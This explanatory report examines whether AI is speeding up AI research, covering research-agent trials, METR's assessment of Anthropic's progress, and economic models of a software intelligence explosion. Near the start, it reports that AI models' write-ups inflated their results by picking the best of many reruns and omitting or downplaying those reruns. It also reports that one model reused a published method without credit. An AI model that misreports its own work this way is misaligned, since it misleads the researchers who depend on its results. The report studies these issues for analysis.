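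Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs. Scores vary randomly, so picking the best of many runs makes even a useless method look good. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of twenty about 1.9. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If a person has to check every result, AI saves much less research time.

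Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original method, so implementing the idea was also difficult and took more skill or persistence than these models had.

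The test covered only one discovery, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Most human researchers given 3,000 hours of chip time would probably not match that discovery either. The result is strong evidence that these models could not reliably produce a good new training method on their own, but weaker evidence that they were worse at this than a typical researcher.

### Answering an open research question

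For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer each question and write a paper, which the same researchers reviewed. The agents could not have found the answers online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problems.

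The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers. A second model with different supporting software failed in much the same way. The researchers spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and describe what went wrong in their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

Some of the agents' initial ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents soon dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. AI reviewers that the agents consulted pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers. Both agents stopped hours before the deadline with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

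Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The essay acknowledges that its writers are known for their position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with other views, and the team still disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or became stuck on their early conclusions.

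One reader pointed out that the test measured the supporting software as well as the model, because the software helps an agent manage its time, budget and notes. Better software might fix the unspent budgets without a better model, but it is less likely to fix the decision to abandon a promising idea because of bad data.

Agents do better on projects where progress is easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that they could complete software projects like this that would take people days or weeks, such as recreating a complex program without seeing its code. They were much weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment.

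Results on ordinary research work are mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. Earlier, in February 2026, one Epoch AI researcher had tried to automate his own job and AI failed every task, though he used different tasks.

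### Is AI getting better at choosing what to do?

In interviews for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), AI researchers thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The results since then mostly support this. Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals.

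One of Anthropic's regular tests shows how good models have become at improving code when the goal is fixed. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

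To test judgment, Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, gave the better answer 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The 13-point rise is about twice the standard error for samples of this size, so it is probably real but could be chance.

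These were moments when the researcher was easy to beat. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Suppose a fifth of a researcher's choices have room for improvement. Using the 64% and 20% figures, Mythos Preview would choose better than the researcher about 29% of the time overall:

0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% = 29%

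The AI system would suggest something better than the researcher's choice more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's choices were flawed. It could still be useful as an adviser if the researcher could recognise its better suggestions.

Agents have also beaten people at finding methods when they can measure success quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, closing a quarter of the gap would mean reaching 65%. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem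 and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on larger models. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results, which suggests that they did not need human guidance on which approaches to try.

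But each training run took only about 30 minutes on one chip, so an agent could try many ideas and keep the best. If each idea has a 2% chance of working, 48 attempts in a day give a 62% chance of at least one success, while three attempts give only 6%. Good judgment matters more when each attempt takes a lot of computing. A lab can't try 48 versions of a training run that occupies 29,000 chips for 100 days, although it can test many ideas on smaller models first.

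Cheap attempts do not always lead to interesting discoveries, either. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents try to improve a defined score. The changes that worked were small, such as adjusting constants in the training procedure. Some only changed the random seed, which determines a run's random choices. Karpathy considered the adjustments real but not groundbreaking, and found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

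The evidence about choosing between ideas is more direct. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, and in some cases outperformed human experts. This ability could help a lab decide which expensive experiments to run, but it is narrower than choosing a research programme, because someone has to provide the two ideas and the test.

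How much the remaining gap matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that AI can speed up narrow work with measurable results, such as making models more efficient, but that this will not lead to explosive progress. The switch to transformers accounted for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, which gives some support to the second view. But a lab that can test far more ideas may find the next such change sooner, even if its agents are poor at predicting which idea will work.

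## Has automation made the labs' progress faster?

AI now does a large share of the work at the leading labs, but a lab's overall progress speeds up much less than the tasks it automates. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The estimate is the best evidence so far that automation has sped up progress at a frontier lab, though most of the data behind it is not public.

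### When only part of the work speeds up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect on a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that got faster, and s is how many times faster it got. If a part that took 80% of the time goes ten times faster, it now takes 8% of the original time, while the rest still takes 20%. The whole job then takes 28% as long, so it goes 3.6 times faster. If a part that took half the time becomes instant, the whole job goes only twice as fast.

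| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

A very fast takeoff depends most on speeding up the last few percent of the work, because the parts that stay slow limit overall progress. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress depends on overcoming this limit. In AI research, the slow parts include choosing what to study and waiting for chips. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

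The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but that mix may change. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI. If the extra experiments are worth running, the lab gains more than the formula predicts.

### Trials with software developers

The earliest careful measurements come from ordinary programming, not AI labs. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) cites a randomised experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a task significantly faster than developers without it.

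A trial by METR in early 2025 had the opposite result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

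METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect. The range for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks its estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, on which AI saves 4%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. If the developer submits only the short tasks, the trial would measure a saving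 of 4%. Across all 11 tasks, AI cuts the work from 40 hours to 21.2, a saving of 47%.

The trials therefore suggest that AI tools had begun to help experienced developers by early 2026, but they don't show how much. The 2025 trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up, which is a reason to be careful with surveys inside the labs.

### From more code to more research

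In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. More code can also create work later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied 806 software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor and found that they moved faster in the short term but their code became more complex in the long term.

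The figure may still imply a large gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents more than double a researcher's output if the new code is as good as the old. For example, suppose code and other work are equally important and output grows with the square root of each. Eight times as much code would then make an engineer 2.8 times as productive. If half of the extra code were worthless, the gain would be closer to twofold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

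Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. In April 2026 they estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all its AI tools but every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced the model, estimated that engineering work for research had sped up about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic.

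By October, the average speedup that staff reported from Anthropic's best internal model in informal emoji polls had risen to about twelvefold. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even accurate answers would show how much faster people do their own work, not how much faster the company's models improve.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure Anthropic's progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models. They also learned when most employees had gained access to each model, so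 they could place released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

The main measurement compares how fast scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
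| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The main estimate implies almost two years of ordinary progress in one year. If the earlier pace was about 14 points a year, as on Epoch AI's similar index, the new pace would be about 27.

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the estimate also depends on what METR assumes about the spread of difficulty among the test tasks, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement is therefore cautious. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

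The lower figure for all developers has several possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Anthropic may also have been catching up. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose no faster up to June 2026, but that index uses released models, and Anthropic could have gained on OpenAI without raising the best score much. METR notes that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger.

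Another possibility is that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos Preview and then continued at its old pace. Suppose a lab that normally gains 14 points a year suddenly gains an extra six. After six months, it has gained 13 points instead of seven and seems to be moving 1.9 times as fast. That ratio falls to 1.4 after a year and 1.2 after two, whereas it would stay high if the acceleration lasted.

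Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could fit a single jump, but that the unreleased models do not. Adding recent models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. The ratio should have fallen if progress had returned to its old pace, so the increase is good evidence against a single jump. But the evidence covers only about a year, and part of the increase could still be temporary.

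### Did chips, hiring or AI cause it?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it would have had to grow much faster afterward. Suppose a lab's training compute normally grows fourfold a year and better methods contribute a factor of six, so its effective compute grows 24-fold. If index scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace requires two years' growth in one year, which is 576-fold. If methods still contributed a factor of six, training compute would have to grow 96-fold in that year. METR could check this against Anthropic's internal records. Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations also makes such a surge unlikely.

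More chips could have sped up progress even if training compute did not, because labs also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli argues that this research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, a lab with the same researchers and twice as many chips for experiments improves its methods about 1.4 times as fast. Hiring may also have contributed, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor.

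METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and other factors would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times on their own. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and METR had no comparison group, such as a similar lab without AI tools. The 80% is therefore a judgement based on interviews and internal data, and it is much less certain than the finding about training compute.

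AI was mainly helping people do research. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI was the main cause of a doubling, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

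If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, the extra progress has to come from better methods. In the example above, training compute grows by its usual factor of four, so methods would have to contribute a factor of 144 in a year (576 ÷ 4) instead of six, or about 2.8 years of their usual improvement. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times the usual rate.

Finding better methods takes both researchers and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so with the usual supply of chips, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of the researchers' labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. The requirement rises further as the easiest ideas run out, and Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is ten times as much labour.

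Cotra's result is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls, but the agreement is weak support for either figure, because the polls were informal and Cotra's result depends heavily on its assumptions. For instance, if other factors caused half of the acceleration, much less help from AI would be enough to explain the rest.

By the same calculation, if researchers worked only 1.6 times as fast, which was the spring 2026 estimate for engineering, methods would improve about 1.26 times as fast and overall progress would speed up by only about 15%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. So if METR's estimate is right, either AI has become much more helpful since the spring, the earlier estimates were too low, or something other than AI contributed more.

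### What Anthropic redacted

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark result but not most of METR's reasons for thinking that the acceleration is real and that AI caused most of it.

The hidden evidence may not settle the question either. METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain. Anthropic's McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

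*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR, so it did not depend on Anthropic for payment, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR depends on those companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose some of that access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

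### Anthropic's threshold for a doubling

Anthropic has its own reason to measure whether its progress has doubled. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, includes an early-warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, or when it expects this to happen. In either case, AI must be a plausible cause.

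In its earlier risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic paid little attention to partial automation. It argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also pointed out that research could speed up greatly before AI fully automated it. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence.

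In its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. Brinsa describes a private version of the report that was more uncertain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

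METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

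The assessment does not settle this, because its baseline differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If progress in METR's period was 20% slower than that, an acceleration of 1.9 times would shrink to about 1.5 times under the policy's baseline. But AI was probably already helping a little in 2025, and removing its help from the baseline would make the acceleration look larger. Even if the baselines matched, METR's main estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether the company's acceleration was above or below two.

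### A doubling and a sudden takeoff

METR's result is the strongest direct evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own development. It measures whether the models improved faster, not just how much code was written or how many tasks were completed. It would be more convincing if another lab showed the same change. It also covers only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train on and score.

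A doubling also fits a slow takeoff, in which each generation of AI helps somewhat more than the last. It is strongest as evidence against the view that automation would have no noticeable effect on progress for many years. If a reader thinks a doubling by late 2026 is one and a half times as likely under a fast takeoff as under a slow one, a 25% chance of a fast takeoff would rise to 33%. Any increase should go to the version in which research speeds up inside a large company, because the finding isn't evidence for the version in which a small team has a new algorithm.

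At twice the usual pace, five years of ordinary progress would take two and a half years. Fitting it into four weeks would require 65 times the usual pace. By Amdahl's law, a lab could reach that speed only if it made more than 98% of its work, including the experiments, almost instant. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a separate note, METR (2026) describes how shortages of data or compute could still cause an acceleration to fade.

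## Would automated AI research feed on itself?

AI has begun to speed up AI research, but the speedup will sustain itself only if better AI adds to research faster than new ideas become harder to find. Economists express this balance as a number, r, and progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1. Published central estimates range from 0.8 to 4, but a shortage of chips for experiments could make the true figure lower.

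### The returns to research

Suppose an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough improvements to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need only six weeks, so progress speeds up. This example comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a March 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress of this kind on a fixed number of chips.

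The general version is a standard model of economic growth applied to AI:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of software, R is the amount of research under way and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people or AI systems working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above zero because researchers find the easy improvements first.

If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much of it, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if r = λ ÷ β is above 1. The table assumes β = 0.5 and a first doubling time of one month.

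| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings after 3 months | Doublings after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 93% | 3.2 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 3.0 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 107% | 2.8 | 9 |

In the top row, A becomes infinite after about 15 months, though real software would reach some limit first. The rows are very similar after three months, so a lab might not be able to tell early on that it was in an explosion. Even in the bottom row, where progress is slowing, software improves about 500-fold in the first year.

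### How researchers have estimated r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If efficiency doubles every nine months and total research doubles every 12 or 13 months, r is about 1.4.

That is Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition, which Forethought considers the best data available. It covers 2012 to 2022, measures research by the number of researchers in the field, and has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A much rougher calculation for algorithms in general gives about 4, because their efficiency has typically improved by 28% a year while the number of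 programmers grew by about 7%.

These figures mostly measure how much less computing a system needs for the same result. Forethought raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after pretraining. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in all these fields got more chips every year but would not in a software intelligence explosion.

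*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate of r, based on language models. It combined four studies and found that the computing needed for a given result fell about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading labs grew about 2.36-fold a year, so r is ln 2.5 ÷ ln 2.36, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli argues that efficiency is not enough, because a million copies of a weak AI researcher may never match one excellent person. The share of research tasks that AI can do also has to grow quickly, or the tasks left to people will slow down the research. Using METR's time horizons and the range of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimated that each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This estimate is probably too optimistic for a real lab, where agents fail at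 much shorter tasks than they do in METR's tests.

The share of tasks grew fast enough in 85% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency grew fast enough in 56%. Both grew fast enough in 49%, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The pace of efficiency gains mattered most. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so it cannot be used to answer the main objection to a software intelligence explosion.

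### Was the loop strong enough in 2026?

AI could also set off a self-sustaining acceleration before it automates all research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each improvement in AI would have to raise research productivity for this to happen. They assumed that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, and estimated that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%, to sustain the acceleration.

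The best available estimate was that each point of improvement in Anthropic's models made its staff about 9% more productive. In April 2026, the staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was unclear, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain, which would make the feedback loop even weaker, but they also think the benefit per point has been rising.

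In the October 2026 polls, staff reported a twelvefold gain, three times the April figure. If Anthropic's models gained about 13 points in those six months, as METR's estimate of their pace suggests, the reported gain again grew by about 9% per point, so the polls do not clearly show a further rise in that rate. But these informal polls are weak evidence.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may speed up progress only temporarily. If AI can improve only one of two equally expensive parts of training, the total cost can fall by half at most, as with Amdahl's law. Some methods also have little room to improve. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so AI might keep getting better at optimising code without making the discoveries that would improve AI in other ways.

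### A simulation of the explosion

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what would happen after AI had automated all AI research. They assumed that a company could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and that the supply of chips would stop growing. In the simulation, software progress immediately became between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

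They started from the image-recognition estimate of r and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Labs keep finding better methods to use after pretraining | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing in number | 3 |
| Researchers have no larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
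| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on these judgements. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and chips contribute equally to research, which would suggest halving r when the number of chips is fixed. If they had done that instead of lowering r from 4 to 3, the final figure would be about 0.8, and progress would slow after the initial jump. They chose a smaller reduction partly because the most useful experiments are about as large as the leading models, and labs have not been able to run many more of those even as their chips multiplied. They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r.

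They also had to guess how far software could improve before reaching a limit. They estimate that a person learns with about 10^24 operations over a lifetime, while the first AI able to replace all researchers might take 10^28 to train. Matching human learning would therefore cut the computation needed by a factor of about 10,000, and better data and learning methods might cut it much further. They estimate a total improvement of between a million-fold and 10^16-fold. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit.

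The table shows how often the simulation fitted at least three or ten years of AI progress into a short period.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Because about half of past progress came from more chips, matching three years of overall progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress over a full year could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years, and might be more than ten times as fast. They think it would not be 30 times as fast without a completely different approach to AI, such as the one Byrnes expects.

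They admit that these figures depend heavily on guesswork and subjective judgement, and recommend taking at most the first digit seriously. One source for the initial speedup, for example, was a survey of five researchers whose answers ranged from twofold to twentyfold. The percentages are useful mainly for showing what follows from a plausible set of guesses.

### When chips limit the research

The most important objection is that AI can multiply the number of researchers but not the number of chips they need for experiments. New chips and data centres take far too long to arrive during a takeoff of a few weeks. Economists model the two inputs with this formula:

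research input = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the number of chips for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, with both set to 1 at the start. The weight w measures the importance of chips, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are poor substitutes. In that case, as L grows without limit and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero and research input approaches w^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −1, this limit is 2, so unlimited research labour would only double the research input.

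| ρ, with equal weights | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson discusses ρ = −0.2 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where the maximum pace is about 30 times the current one. Any cap would eventually end the explosion, because research input would stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find, but progress could still become very fast before then. The maximum also depends on w. If chips have a weight of two thirds, it falls from 32 to about 7.6 times the current pace for ρ = −0.2, and from 2 to 1.5 times for ρ = −1.

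Cotra estimated that Anthropic's training methods were improving two to three times as fast as usual. This is some evidence against the lowest caps, because such a speedup would be difficult under a twofold cap on research input. However, Anthropic also had more chips for experiments than before, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of labour.

### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

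Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace chips. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company for one year.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), between labour and chips. The two replace each other easily when σ is above 1, and limit each other when it is below 1. When Whitfill and Wu counted the total amount of computing, σ was 2.58, which would allow an explosion if r were high enough. When they instead counted the number of experiments as large as the leading models, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers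 would be useless without more experiments.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher. Use has risen far more than the price has fallen, so σ is 2 and computing and labour look like good substitutes. Now suppose that leading models also need 100 times as much computing, and that useful experiments have to grow by the same factor. Each researcher can run only as many experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. The companies have not replaced any experiments with labour despite the higher cost, so σ is zero.

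Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research computing for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This keeps the ratio of research computing to model size constant, which pushes the second estimate towards zero. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. In the first estimate, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way.

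### Ways around a shortage of chips

AI researchers might learn more from smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs. But researchers who worked only with small models could miss ideas that, like the transformer, show their full advantage only at large scale.

Better choices could also make each experiment more useful. Forethought suggests that large numbers of automated researchers could find bugs before a run starts, compare many possible experiments in advance, and stop a run as soon as it has answered the question. In interviews for the *AI 2027* forecast, human AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the chips would slow their progress by 40%. The formula with equal weights and ρ = −1 predicts 82%, so their guess suggests a much weaker bottleneck, although none of them had tried working under that limit at a leading lab for long.

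More efficient software also lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips. If a method halves the computing needed to train a GPT-3-sized model, the lab can run twice as many experiments of that size. Labour and experiments then grow together as software improves, and the cap disappears. Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this, because the leading models benefit from the same gains and can grow just as quickly. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models or can stay at a fixed size.

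Training can become a bottleneck even if experiments do not. A run that takes two months would delay each new generation, but the lab could use part of its efficiency gains to shorten the run. With a 30-fold gain, it could cut the run to a third of its length and still have ten times the effective compute. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the results barely changed. A more serious problem would arise if the best new methods worked only with more compute than the lab had. Cunningham and colleagues show that ability could then stop improving no matter how many methods AI discovered.

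### What better evidence would look like

Outsiders mostly lack the figures required for the models, including training compute since 2024 and how much labs spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents. Tadepalli notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Better statistics on the past would help, but labour and the number of chips have almost always grown together, so they could not show what happens when only labour grows.

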